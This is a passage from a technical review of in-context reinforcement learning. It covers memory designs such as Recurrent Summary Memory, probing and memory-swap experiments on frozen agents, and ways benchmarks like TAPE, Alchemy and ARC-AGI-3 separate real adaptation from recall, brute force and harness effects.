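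CV-ICRL adds an estimate of how well the agent is currently doing. For each learning history, the researchers saved 40 versions of the recorded agent, measured each version's average score, and attached that score to every step the version had played. The transformer learns to predict this score along with the action. During a test, it adds its prediction to the context at every step, so later actions can depend on it.

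Zhang and colleagues tested CV-ICRL on six types of task in Minigrid, a set of grid worlds with walls, lava, keys and doors. Its average score was higher than Algorithm Distillation's on all six, but the gains were small, ranging from 0.003 (0.918 to 0.921) to 0.044 (0.911 to 0.955). On five of the six, fewer of its attempts scored at least 5% below the previous attempt.

These tests say little about adaptation, because the new tasks changed the layout and kept the type of task from training. On one type, CV-ICRL averaged 0.945 over all its attempts and 0.949 on the last, so there was hardly anything left for it to learn during the episode. A second experiment with four types of task that were absent from training is more informative. These are the average scores:

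| New type of task | Algorithm Distillation | CV-ICRL | Decision-Pretrained Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, small grid | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Key and door, larger grid | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Four connected rooms | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Lava crossing, larger grid | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

Even these tasks reuse familiar parts, since the training set already had locked doors and lava.

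Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the transformer uses the number it writes. The average score on one type of task fell from 0.94 to 0.09 when they replaced the number with zero throughout a test, and to 0.29 when they froze it at its first value. This is probably because low numbers accompanied poor play in the recordings, so the transformer imitates poor play when it reads a low number.

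That would also help explain the method's stability. In the Minigrid tests that replaced or froze the number, the software normally recorded the highest estimate so far rather than the latest, so a bad attempt could never lower it. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how much of the gain comes from this choice. Keeping the highest estimate suits a task that stays the same, but it could mislead the agent if the rules changed.

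## What must the agent remember, and what does its memory hold?

Because the weights stay fixed, anything the agent knows about the current task has to be in its memory. At each step, the network computes

$$z_t = g(z_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z_t).$$

Here $x_t$ contains the newest observation, the last action and its reward, and $z_t$ is everything the agent carries forward. The weights determine $g$ and $\pi$. If two histories lead to the same $z_t$, the agent behaves the same way after both, even if the histories come from different tasks.

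Some tasks need very little memory. In the puzzle with four levers, an agent that tries the levers in turn has to remember only its last pull and whether the door opened. If each lever works only some of the time, the agent needs a tally for each one. In XLand-MiniGrid, an agent needs to remember which pairs of objects it has tried and what happened.

### Does the task need memory?

A higher score from a network with memory doesn't prove that remembering helped. Tao and colleagues hid the positions or velocities of simulated robots from the agent. More often than not, a recurrent network with these partial observations outscored a memoryless network that saw the full state. Remembering can't explain that, because the memoryless network already had all the information.

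They therefore look for environments that are "memory improvable", meaning that an agent scores higher when it receives more information about the state and everything else stays roughly the same. The gap in score between the memoryless agent and the better-informed one is how much a good memory could gain. Their POBAX suite contains environments with such a gap. In the T-Maze, the agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor showing which way to turn at the far end. The suite also includes a version of the survival game Crafter that hides the player's inventory. In 30 training runs per environment, Tao and colleagues found that three memory methods all scored between the two agents.

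POBAX mostly tests memory for hidden state. For hidden rules, the better-informed agent can be the XLand-MiniGrid agent that received the rules and goal as input.

### Memory designs

Memory designs differ in how much they store and what they discard. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained several designs with the same learning algorithm, inputs and amount of experience. Most of these are transformers, which use attention to look up stored steps.

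| Design | What it keeps | Size per agent after 4,000 steps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state (a GRU network) | A fixed list of numbers, updated at every step | 3.1 KB | Exact records, even of recent steps |
| Full-history attention | Every step | 24.58 MB, and growing | Nothing, but each decision takes more computation as the history grows |
| Sliding window | The last 40 steps | 246.1 KB | The records of all earlier steps |
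| Growing summaries (Memo) | Four summary tokens for every 32 steps | 3.24 MB, and growing | Details of earlier steps |
| Rewritten summary (Recurrent Summary Memory) | Up to 32 recent steps and four summary tokens | 249.9 KB | Whatever a rewrite leaves out |

With full-history attention, a robot making ten decisions per second would need about 5 GB of memory after a day. A language-model harness that drops the model's past reasoning makes a similar trade-off, losing information to save space.

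### Recurrent Summary Memory

Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM) is the design that Wang and colleagues propose. It works in segments of 32 steps:

1. The agent adds each step to a buffer. To choose an action, a small transformer attends to the buffer and the summary.
2. When the buffer is full and another step arrives, the transformer reads the old summary and the 32 steps and writes a new summary.
3. The new summary replaces the old one, and the buffer is emptied.

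The summary has four tokens, each a list of 256 numbers. They take up about 4 KB of the 250 KB, and the buffer takes up nearly all the rest. In a run of 4,000 steps, the agent rewrites the summary more than 120 times, so a fact from the first segment has to survive every rewrite.

The network learns what to keep through reward rather than explicit instruction. It can do this because the training algorithm replays whole tasks and traces the effect of each decision back through all the earlier summaries. On a card-counting test, blocking this signal between segments lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 91.4%, and a version that never carried a summary forward reached 68.0%.

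Wang and colleagues used four benchmarks:

- **Dark Key-to-Door**, the search for an invisible key and door, here in an 8-by-8 room with many attempts in 500 steps.
- **CountRecall**, in which 104 cards from four categories appear one by one and the agent has to say how many of a given category it has seen.
- **MazeRunner**, in which the agent visits three known positions in order, but doesn't know where the walls are or which action moves it in which direction.
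- **The T-Maze**, with a corridor of 128 cells in the test.

MazeRunner is the only benchmark with anything like a hidden rule, in that the agent isn't told what the controls do. Each design was trained three times on each benchmark, for eight million steps per run, and then tested with frozen weights on 256 held-out tasks.

At the training length, RSM did about as well as the designs with growing memories. In CountRecall, RSM answered 98.9% of questions correctly, compared with 99.8% for full-history attention and 93.0% for the GRU. In MazeRunner, RSM reached 80% of the goals and Memo reached 86%. Every design with a working long-term memory solved the T-Maze perfectly. The version of RSM without a summary always turned the same way, so it was right about half the time.

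The differences became much larger when the frozen agents ran for 4,000 steps, eight times the training length in Key-to-Door and MazeRunner. The table shows doors opened or goals reached per 500 steps, with the sliding window tested only on unchanged tasks:

| Design | Key-to-Door, training length | Same room, last 500 of 4,000 steps | New room every 500 steps | Same maze, last 500 of 4,000 steps | New maze every 1,000 steps, fourth maze |
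|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 29.1 | 46.0 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 | 1.6 | 19.1 | 16.1 |
| Full history | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Memo | 29.6 | 10.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Sliding window | 24.1 | 4.9 | – | 2.6 | – |
| RSM without a summary | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 19.2 | 17.9 |

RSM's score in the unchanged room rose to 46 doors because it no longer had to search. In the unchanged maze, the version without a summary still reached 19 goals, so most of RSM's performance there came from the 32-step buffer.

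The full-history transformer's poor results don't show that full-history attention is a bad memory in general. The sliding-window transformer labels each step with its position in the run, so after step 500 it receives labels that never appeared in training. The full-history transformer uses the same network and presumably has the same problem. RSM's labels restart with every segment. When Wang and colleagues erased the memory after every attempt in the unchanged maze, Memo recovered to 22.2 goals, but the full-history transformer stayed at 0.7. Old records seem to have harmed Memo, while something else held back the full-history transformer. Training on longer runs might help both.

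How the agent updates its summary also matters. A variant that added new information to the old summary instead of replacing it reached only 5.0 goals in the unchanged maze, and its summary values grew to tens of times the size of RSM's. In Key-to-Door, one token worked about as well as sixteen.

### When old information becomes wrong

In the runs with new rooms, the agents kept their memory when the room changed, without any signal that it had changed. RSM opened a door in 34% of the later rooms and then returned to it repeatedly. The other designs that carried old information opened a door in at most 15% of rooms. The version without a summary opened one in 72% of rooms, although it couldn't use what it had found on the next attempt. Remembering the previous room seems to have made the search harder, much like the perseverative errors in the card-sorting test. The agents had never trained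 on a room that changed, so they had little reason to learn when to forget.

In MazeRunner, the walls and goals changed but the controls did not, so part of the old knowledge remained useful. RSM needed about 200 steps for its first attempt in each new maze, about the same as in the first maze. The old maze didn't slow it down, but already knowing the controls brought no obvious gain.

In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) trained agents to handle changing information. Their Endless T-Maze joins several corridors, each with a new cue that replaces the last. With ten corridors of random length up to ten cells, an LSTM succeeded every time and no other design succeeded more than 1% of the time. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a learned "forget gate" that controls how much of the old memory to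 erase. In a follow-up comparison, a recurrent network without gates did much worse, and a GRU, which has simpler gates, came closer to the LSTM.

The transformer in this study was right only about half the time even with a single corridor, where there is nothing to replace, so its failures on longer chains aren't evidence of a specific difficulty with rewriting. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that rare rewards made its training unstable. Wang and colleagues trained a full-history transformer with a different algorithm, and it solved a much longer T-Maze.

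Color-Cubes, a harder test, requires the agent to update some facts and keep others. The agent must reach a cube of a given colour while other cubes jump to new places. Every design scored zero on the medium and hardest versions. None of the five agents compared could always see the colours, so the zeros may reflect the task's overall difficulty rather than a failure of memory.

### Tampering with the summary

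An agent might carry a summary and ignore it. Wang and colleagues tested this by interfering with RSM's memory while the weights stayed frozen.

They first cleared the summary at the end of every segment and left the buffer alone. This removed the benefit of the summary on all four benchmarks. In CountRecall and the long MazeRunner runs, the agent did worse than one trained without a summary. Next, they kept the summary but blocked the agent's attention to it. Performance in Key-to-Door fell to the level of the agent trained without a summary, and in CountRecall it fell below that. Blocking attention to the earlier steps in the buffer lowered performance about as much, so the agent relies on both the summary and the buffer.

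Damage of this kind shows that the agent needs the summary, but reveals little about its contents. Clearing the summary also misleads the network, because it restores a starting value that the network normally sees only at the beginning of a run. The network may then behave as if the run had just begun and, in CountRecall, as if it hadn't seen any cards.

Wang and colleagues got more specific evidence by replacing the agent's summary, at the end of one segment, with the summary from an agent on a different task. On its next attempt in Key-to-Door, the agent went first to the other room's key position far more often than it did with its own summary or a cleared one. It then opened fewer doors for the rest of the run than an agent whose summary had been cleared. In CountRecall, the agent gave the other task's counts until the next rewrite of the summary, after which its answers moved partly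 back towards the correct ones. The swap steered the agent towards the other task in particular, which would not have happened if the agent had only needed some summary to function normally.

The swap doesn't show that the summary contains a probability for each possible task, or that swapping would work as well for hidden rules. The reported swaps cover locations and counts, but not MazeRunner's unknown controls.

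### Reading a belief from the memory

A probe is a separate model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the numbers inside a network. Wang and colleagues used a linear probe to recover every count in CountRecall almost perfectly from the summary. In Key-to-Door, they recovered the key's row and column well, but the door's position was harder to recover.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it, and not necessarily that training put it there. Mikulik and colleagues found that an untrained recurrent network often matched the ideal learner's internal state about as well as a trained one. They suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network gives almost every history its own internal state, so a flexible probe can calculate the belief from the history. Using a simple probe and comparing the trained network with an untrained one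 reduces the risk of being misled by this effect.

Mikulik and colleagues used a stricter test on ten prediction problems and four two-lever problems, each 20 steps long. They trained one model to translate the network's memory into the ideal learner's state, and another to do the reverse. For each direction, they checked whether the translated state was close to the real one and whether it led to equally good predictions or rewards.

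Mapping the trained network's states to the ideal learner's states worked very well, but the reverse mapping was not always accurate. A likely reason is that the network remembers more than it needs. When predicting a biased coin, an ideal learner has the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter. The network may have a different state for each sequence, and the ideal learner's state does not determine which one is correct. Reward alone does not penalize the network for keeping harmless extra detail.

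Training the memory to predict can make it more compact. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) trained a network's memory to predict the next observation and reward, and trained only the part that chooses actions to maximize reward. In a task with two ordinary levers, this network and a standard RL² network both earned close to the best possible reward, but the predictive network's memory matched the ideal learner's state more closely.

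On harder problems, the difference affected behaviour. Kuo and colleagues used a version of the eleven-lever problem with one informative lever. RL² learned to pull that lever but didn't use the clue consistently, while the predictive network played optimally. The two networks also differed on a version of the Tiger problem in which the tiger can move. The agent must choose between a door with a treasure (+10) and one with a tiger (−100), and it can listen for a noisy clue, which loses it 1 point. After training with clues that were right 70% of the time, both networks faced clues that were right 80% of the time. The predictive network scored −15.9 and RL² scored −25.6.

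RSM learned from reward alone, yet its summary contained the counts and the key's position, which is compatible with Kuo's result. Wang's probes tested whether the memory contained the information, while the two-way translation also tests whether the memory contains much else.

### Calculations stored with the history

A transformer's memory can hold conclusions as well as records. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on recorded exploration, in the same way as the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. They tested it on new mazes where every place looked unfamiliar, then examined the best of five trained models.

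In a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden reward, the transformer usually needed to see the reward only once. In over 60% of tests, it took a shortcut that was not in the recorded path, compared with 2% for a chance policy. By the second layer, a probe could recover the agent's position and the direction of the goal from the stored steps. The transformer made worse choices when the stored steps near the agent or the goal were hidden from that layer, which suggests that it compares the two positions there.

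In a branching maze with 127 places, the agent has to choose left or right at only six, all on the route from the entrance to the reward. Elsewhere, going back towards the entrance is generally best. The transformer appears to mark the stored steps that are on the route to the reward. When Fang and Rajan restricted its last layer to stored steps involving the agent's current place, the agent's choices were unaffected. When they also excluded the steps on that route, the agent's choices got worse.

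Fang and Rajan conclude that the transformer doesn't plan a path at the moment of decision, because it could choose well without attending to the places between itself and the goal. But it may already have used those places in earlier layers, where the marks seem to spread outwards from the reward as stored steps exchange information. Blocking information at one point in the network therefore can't show that the network never needed it.

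### Loops in recurrent memory

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a recurrent memory once the agent has solved its task. Their agents repeatedly attempted the same maze or video-game level, keeping their memory between attempts. As the agents settled on a route, their internal states began to trace the same loop in each attempt. This happened with plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, and with two very different training methods. After a small disturbance, the internal state returned to the loop.

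Similar routes produced loops that lay close together. To test whether this geometry affected behaviour, Li and colleagues gave an agent the internal state that corresponded to the best route, but randomised everything except the part most closely related to the route. The agent typically settled on its route after about 50 steps instead of 250, because it could skip the search. Randomising only the related part removed the advantage. Unlike swapping the entire memory, this test shows which part carries the useful information.

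The study covers repeated attempts at an unchanged task and doesn't explain how rewards first guide the memory to the right loop. A memory that returns to its old loop after a disturbance might also be slow to respond when the task changes. The GRU's poor results in new Key-to-Door rooms would fit that explanation, but nobody has tested it there.

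## How can a test tell adaptation from memorised behaviour?

Swapping one agent's memory for another's shows whether the agent uses what it has seen, but this requires access to the agent's internals. Most tests produce only a score, and an agent can earn a good score without working out the task.

Suppose that lever 2 opens the door in every training episode of the lever puzzle. A network that learns to pull it every time scores 10 out of 10 in training and 0 when any other lever is right. The table compares it with three other agents, each with ten pulls:

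| What the agent does | Points if lever 2 is right | Points if lever 4 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always pulls lever 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Pulls 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2 and so on, whatever happens | 3 | 2 |
| Tries lever 1, then lever 2, and otherwise settles on lever 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Tries the levers in order and stays with the one that works | 9 | 7 |

A network trained only on episodes where lever 1, 2 or 3 is correct could learn to settle on lever 3 after two failures. In those episodes it uses feedback and behaves exactly like the agent in the last row, so a test can only tell them apart with an episode where lever 4 is correct.

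Larger environments have the same problem in more forms:

| How an agent can score without inferring the task | Usual control |
|---|---|
| It recalls solutions from training | Held-out rules, and a check that the agent improves across attempts |
| It follows a fixed heuristic that ignores the hidden rule | Comparison with a memoryless agent and an ideal observer, or a rule change mid-episode |
| It tries everything within the step limit | Tight budgets and dead ends |
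| It trained on so many similar tasks that the test tasks are near copies | Private tests unlike the public ones |
| Its harness contains human knowledge about the tasks | Private tests, with the same plain harness for every model |

### Held-out rules

A test on held-out rules is easiest to interpret if only the rules change. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) is a benchmark built on this principle. The agent sees a row of 32 cells, each filled or empty, and has 32 steps to empty them all. At each step it flips one cell, and then a hidden rule updates the whole row.

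The rule is an elementary cellular automaton, in which a cell's next value depends only on its own value and its two neighbours' values. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule sets whether the middle cell becomes filled or empty for each pattern, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules. The goal, observations and actions are the same in training and in the test, but the test uses 30 rules that did not appear in training.

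Pan trained seven types of agent, with 20 runs for each. The agents succeeded in 6.2–8.2% of episodes on the training rules and 3.6–5.6% on the held-out rules. Each type's success rate was 30–42% lower on the held-out rules.

The new rules may also have been harder, though. Pan's selection method picked rules that differ from one another as much as possible, and 22 of the 30 were chaotic, meaning they produce irregular patterns. When Pan separately trained agents on one rule at a time, they nearly always succeeded on rules 0 and 4 but never on the chaotic rules 30 and 110, even though there was nothing to infer. A drop in performance from training rules to held-out rules can therefore reflect difficulty as well as novelty. DeepMind's team corrected for difficulty by scaling AdA's scores to what was achievable on each task.

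Some rules are also too easy to test adaptation. Rule 0 empties every cell at the first update, whatever the agent does. Under rule 128, a cell stays filled only if it and both its neighbours are filled, so stretches of filled cells shrink from both ends until they disappear. An agent that flips cells at random will usually win under rules like these. When success rates are below 10%, wins under a few such rules can make up a large part of the score.

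Pan also wrote an agent by hand that keeps a probability for each candidate rule. It chooses actions that should bring the row closer to empty, with a bonus for actions that help identify the rule. It succeeded in 27.3% of episodes on the training rules and 20.2% on the held-out ones, more than three times as often as the best trained agents. Inferring the rule evidently helps a lot here. It may not remove the drop between training and held-out rules, although part of that drop is probably due to the difficulty of the chaotic rules.

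A planner that knew the true rule did slightly worse, at 18.7%, because it compared only 512 random action sequences and looked only eight steps ahead. Knowing the rule therefore doesn't guarantee a high score in TAPE.

Most of the trained agents choose each action from the current row and the step count, so they can't infer the rule by comparing what happened after earlier flips. Doubling the number of steps in the test slightly lowered every agent's success rate, although extra steps should help an agent that is working out the rule. Pan notes that the study leaves out recurrent agents with long memories, which are the ones that might adapt. The results show that standard agents do worse on new rules, but they give little evidence about whether a network with memory would.

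### Comparison with reference players

A score is easier to interpret when compared with the scores of players whose knowledge the designers control. Wang and colleagues used this approach when they introduced Alchemy in 2021. They trained two strong agents of the time, VMPO (with a transformer memory) and IMPALA (with a recurrent one), for 20 billion steps each, then froze the weights and ran 1,000 test episodes.

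| Player | How it plays | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | As trained | 140.2 |
| Random heuristic | Picks a stone, dips it in random potions until it is worth +15, banks it and starts on another | 145.7 |
| VMPO, symbolic version | As trained | 155.4 |
| VMPO, 3D version | As trained | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer | Knows how chemistries vary and infers the current one | 284.4 |
| Oracle | Knows the current chemistry from the start | 288.5 |

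VMPO's score of 156 looks weak against the baselines, since it covered only about 8% of the distance between the random heuristic and the ideal observer. IMPALA did worse than the heuristic. A good player loses few points by having to discover the chemistry, as the ideal observer scored only four points less than the oracle. One attempt is generally enough to rule out most chemistries.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause of the failure. VMPO did no better in the symbolic version, so vision and hand control don't explain the low score. They also found that the ideal observer used fewer potions in the tenth attempt than in the first, because by then it knew what each one did, while VMPO's use didn't fall.

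They next calculated how many chemistries were still possible, given the results that VMPO had seen. Its experiments had effectively revealed the chemistry, but it failed to use this evidence. They also wrote two artificial players that were identical except that only one had built-in knowledge that potions come in opposite pairs. VMPO's choices looked more like those of the player without this knowledge, as did the random heuristic's.

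The most informative experiments gave VMPO extra information. When it received the true chemistry, it scored close to the ideal observer in the symbolic version. When it received the ideal observer's belief instead, it did almost as well, used fewer potions in later attempts and started to exploit the opposite pairs. The agent could therefore plan with a chemistry it was given, but it could not infer one itself.

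Wang and colleagues also improved the agent's performance by training it to predict features of the scene, such as how many stones of each kind and potions of each colour were present. In the symbolic version, this brought its score close to the ideal observer's without any extra information during the test, so the network could carry out a strategy that it had not learned from reward alone. Later, *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* reported a significant improvement on symbolic Alchemy, using an agent that plans with a model of the game while it plays.

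Some environments, such as ARC-AGI-3, can't have an ideal observer. A simple heuristic can serve as a baseline in any environment, but beating it rules out only that heuristic as an explanation of the agent's behaviour. An agent that scored 200 in Alchemy might have learned part of the chemistry, or it might have found a better way to play without knowing it. Wang and colleagues needed the potion counts and the artificial players because the score alone couldn't distinguish between such explanations.

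### Step limits and dead ends

If a test only checks whether the agent ever opens the door, an agent that picks one of the four levers at random each time succeeds 94% of the time with ten pulls and 68% of the time with four. An agent that never repeats a failed lever always succeeds within four pulls, so the tighter limit separates the two. However, an agent that pulls levers 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, whatever happens, also opens the door every time, so the limit doesn't separate it from an agent that adapts.

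Brute force did well in the ARC-AGI-3 preview competition, which the ARC Prize Foundation ran in the summer of 2025 with three public games and three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58%. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the screens it had seen and scored 6.71%. The Foundation describes both as informed search that tries as many actions as possible to find a win.

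The finished benchmark makes this less rewarding. Automated tests play a million random steps, which must not complete any level after the tutorial. In official runs, an agent must stop after using five times the human baseline number of actions for the level. The benchmark's score, RHAE, squares the ratio of human to agent actions, so a level finished at that limit scores only 4%.

Dead ends, such as those caused by the harmful rules in XLand-MiniGrid, are another way to penalise blind search. But a careful learner can also hit one on its first attempt, so dead ends distinguish it from a blind searcher only after the first attempt.

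Neither control detects recall, because an agent that already knows the solution needs very few actions. The Foundation showed this by releasing a program that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on all the public games.

### Improvement and rule changes

If an agent's weights are frozen and its score rises during an episode, the most likely cause is its interaction history. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this in-context improvement. If the agent is recalling solutions, its score starts high and stays there, and if it is following a fixed heuristic, its score stays level.

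Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking General-Purpose In-Context Learning*, recommend tests in which agents start with low scores and can gain a lot from experience. In their view, a high starting score suggests that the tasks share knowledge that training has put into the weights. They also warn that a model trained on few tasks can memorise them all and use the history only to identify which one it is facing. The agent that settles on lever 3 does this, and its score improves during the episode just as a real searcher's does. Checking for improvement during the episode therefore works only on held-out tasks.

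An agent's score can also rise across attempts for reasons other than adaptation. If an environment resets to exactly the same state, an agent can repeat a lucky sequence of moves without knowing why it worked. XLand-MiniGrid prevents this by moving the objects at every reset. An agent that can see how many attempts remain could also follow a fixed schedule, holding back early and playing well later.

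The starting contents of the history also matter. *Vintix* (2025), an action model trained on 87 control tasks, started new tasks with an empty history, so it could learn only from its own trial and error. It reached 47% of the expert's score on unlocking a door and 31% on opening one inwards. It did no better than random play on another new task, and worse than random play on a fourth. *Vintix II* (2026) tests its model both with a few expert demonstrations in the history and with an empty history. The two results should be reported separately, because a model given demonstrations may simply copy them.

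*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses a stricter test, using lever problems in which the best levers are the opposite of the best ones in training. The agent, with its weights frozen, still improves as its history grows. The paper argues that the agent must have stored a way of learning rather than the training tasks, because memorised answers would point to the wrong levers.

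Changing the rule in the middle of an episode tests whether the agent keeps using new evidence. Suppose the right lever changes from 2 to 4 after the fifth pull. An agent that recalls lever 2 earns nothing from then on, while one that cycles through the levers succeeds as often as before. If an agent's reward drops and then recovers, it was relying on what it had learned and was able to revise it.

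A drop in performance without a recovery is harder to interpret, because a change can make a good learner look worse than an agent that learned nothing if the learner's training never included changes. This happened in the changing Key-to-Door rooms.

### When training leads to recall

Whether a network recalls tasks or infers them depends heavily on how many tasks it trained on. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) studied this with image recognition in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made each task from the same set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels with a random formula and shuffling the labels. A transformer saw the images one at a time and had to predict each label before seeing it. The researchers measured learning as the accuracy of the last prediction minus that of the first.

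They found three stages as the number of training tasks grew:

1. **Memorisation.** The network did well on training tasks from the first image, so it didn't improve during the sequence.
2. **Task identification.** The network improved during the sequence, but only on tasks from training.
3. **General learning.** The network also improved on new tasks, including ones made from pictures of clothing.

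The third stage required at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network. A network that had trained only on digits then learned to classify clothing as well as one that had trained on clothing. After 99 examples it got 62% right, compared with 51% for ordinary gradient descent on the same examples. On colour photographs it reached 19%, where guessing gives 10%, so its general learning ability has limits. Gradient descent reached 15%, which suggests that 99 examples are too few for photographs.

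In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a problem for which they could calculate the exact predictions that recall and inference would each produce. A task is a list of eight hidden numbers, $w$. Each example has eight random inputs, $x$, and an output, $y$, equal to $w \cdot x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The transformer sees up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each output from the examples before it. Training uses a fixed set of $M$ tasks, $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$.

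The best predictor for the training tasks is an ideal learner that considers only those $M$ tasks possible. Its estimate is an average of them, weighted by how well each one fits the examples so far:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2.$$

This is recall, because the estimate can only be a mixture of stored tasks. The best predictor for all possible tasks, known as ridge regression, needs no stored list. It calculates the answer from the examples alone, with $X$ holding the inputs so far and $y$ the outputs:

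$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the recall formula, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The decisive change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that range, more examples of each training task moved the transformer towards recall, while above it they moved it towards ridge regression and made it better on new tasks.

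The recall formula gives the lowest error in training, so a perfectly trained network would use it. That network would treat any task outside its list as impossible, like the lever agent that never considers knocking. Raventós and colleagues conclude that the network handles new tasks because its training doesn't reach that lowest error. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, and adding layers or widening them raised it.

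A smaller transformer trained on about a thousand tasks or fewer came close to ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it. The same network can therefore pass a test on new tasks partway through training and fail it at the end.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorising to generalising in several other settings, including one with balls drawn from urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) explains the shift with two thresholds. The first arises because memorising takes longer as the number of tasks grows, while the general solution takes about the same time to form. The second arises because a network can store and retrieve only a limited number of tasks. Together, these thresholds would account for the effects of both training time and network size in the regression experiments.

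These thresholds come from prediction problems in which the network never chooses an action, so they don't establish how many training games an agent needs. They do show that training on many tasks doesn't guarantee adaptation, which depends on how the number of tasks compares with the network's storage capacity and training time.

### Private games

The ARC Prize Foundation has argued since early 2026 that frontier language models gained an advantage on its older puzzles through very dense training. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The official test puzzles are private, which stops a model from storing the answers.

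Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour code from ARC puzzles without being given it. The prompt contained grids of plain numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. They conclude that ARC data were well represented in the model's training, but they can't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it raised the score.

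The colour code shows that the model was familiar with the format, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the test puzzles or failed to work out their rules. The code is the same for every puzzle, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal what to do with the green cells.

The Foundation worries more about a training loop in which a model invents puzzles of the same type, solves them, checks the answers automatically and trains on its successful reasoning. Repeated millions of times, this could cover the space of puzzles so densely that the model would need little adaptation to solve the test. Keeping the test private does not prevent this if the private puzzles closely resemble ones that anyone can generate.

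ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. Fifty-five of them, the semi-private set, are for testing commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The other 55 are for the official competition, and the Foundation shares them with very few partners.

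The Foundation distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. **Task-specific** overfitting means testing an agent on public games that it trained on or that its designers knew. **Domain-specific** overfitting means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 in general, by training it on many similar games or giving it a harness with strategies written for such games. Private games can detect task-specific overfitting, but a system with domain-specific overfitting could also do well on them.

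Human preparation, in the form of a harness, can raise a model's score greatly on one game and not at all on another. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

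The first result shows that the model could read the screens and play through the normal interface, given a suitable strategy. The Foundation also concludes that success with a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones. This is slightly too strong, because TR87 wasn't one of the three target games either. Unless the researchers already knew a version of it, the harness worked on one new game and failed on another. The results support the narrower claim that a harness can work extremely well on some games and be useless on others, so a score on a few games is weak evidence of performance on the rest.

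For its official leaderboard, the Foundation gives every model the same short prompt and no game-specific help. This removes human strategies, but it can also remove things the model normally relies on. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, though neither setting contains any knowledge of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* now gives two scores for the semi-private games, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses the provider's own memory features.

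Results on the public games need more caution. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), each run starts a fresh agent in an empty workspace, with one chance at the game and no information from earlier runs. But the developers built most of the system while working on one public game, ls20, and they say that only the private games can test how well it generalises.

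These rules can't remove knowledge already stored in a model's weights. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) withheld the name of the benchmark and the identity of each game from the models. But two of the models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came out after the games became public, and either could have recognised a game from its appearance or from how it responds. The study therefore treats its nearly perfect scores as evidence about the public games only.

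### Can dense training teach a general skill?

Training on tasks that resemble the test may teach a model something useful elsewhere, so it is not necessarily overfitting. In the experiments on task diversity, models trained on enough regression tasks learned a method that works on any task of that kind, instead of storing a list of answers. In the image experiments, training on digits helped with clothing. Similarly, a model that has practised on a million invented games may have learned how to explore games.

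Training can even carry over to quite different material. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained transformers on 500,000 texts in made-up languages, each generated by a small random network. They then froze the weights and tested the models on English books spelled out letter by letter. The models' predictions improved as they read more of the text, although they had never trained on a real word. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models picked up only short, common patterns, such as frequent words.

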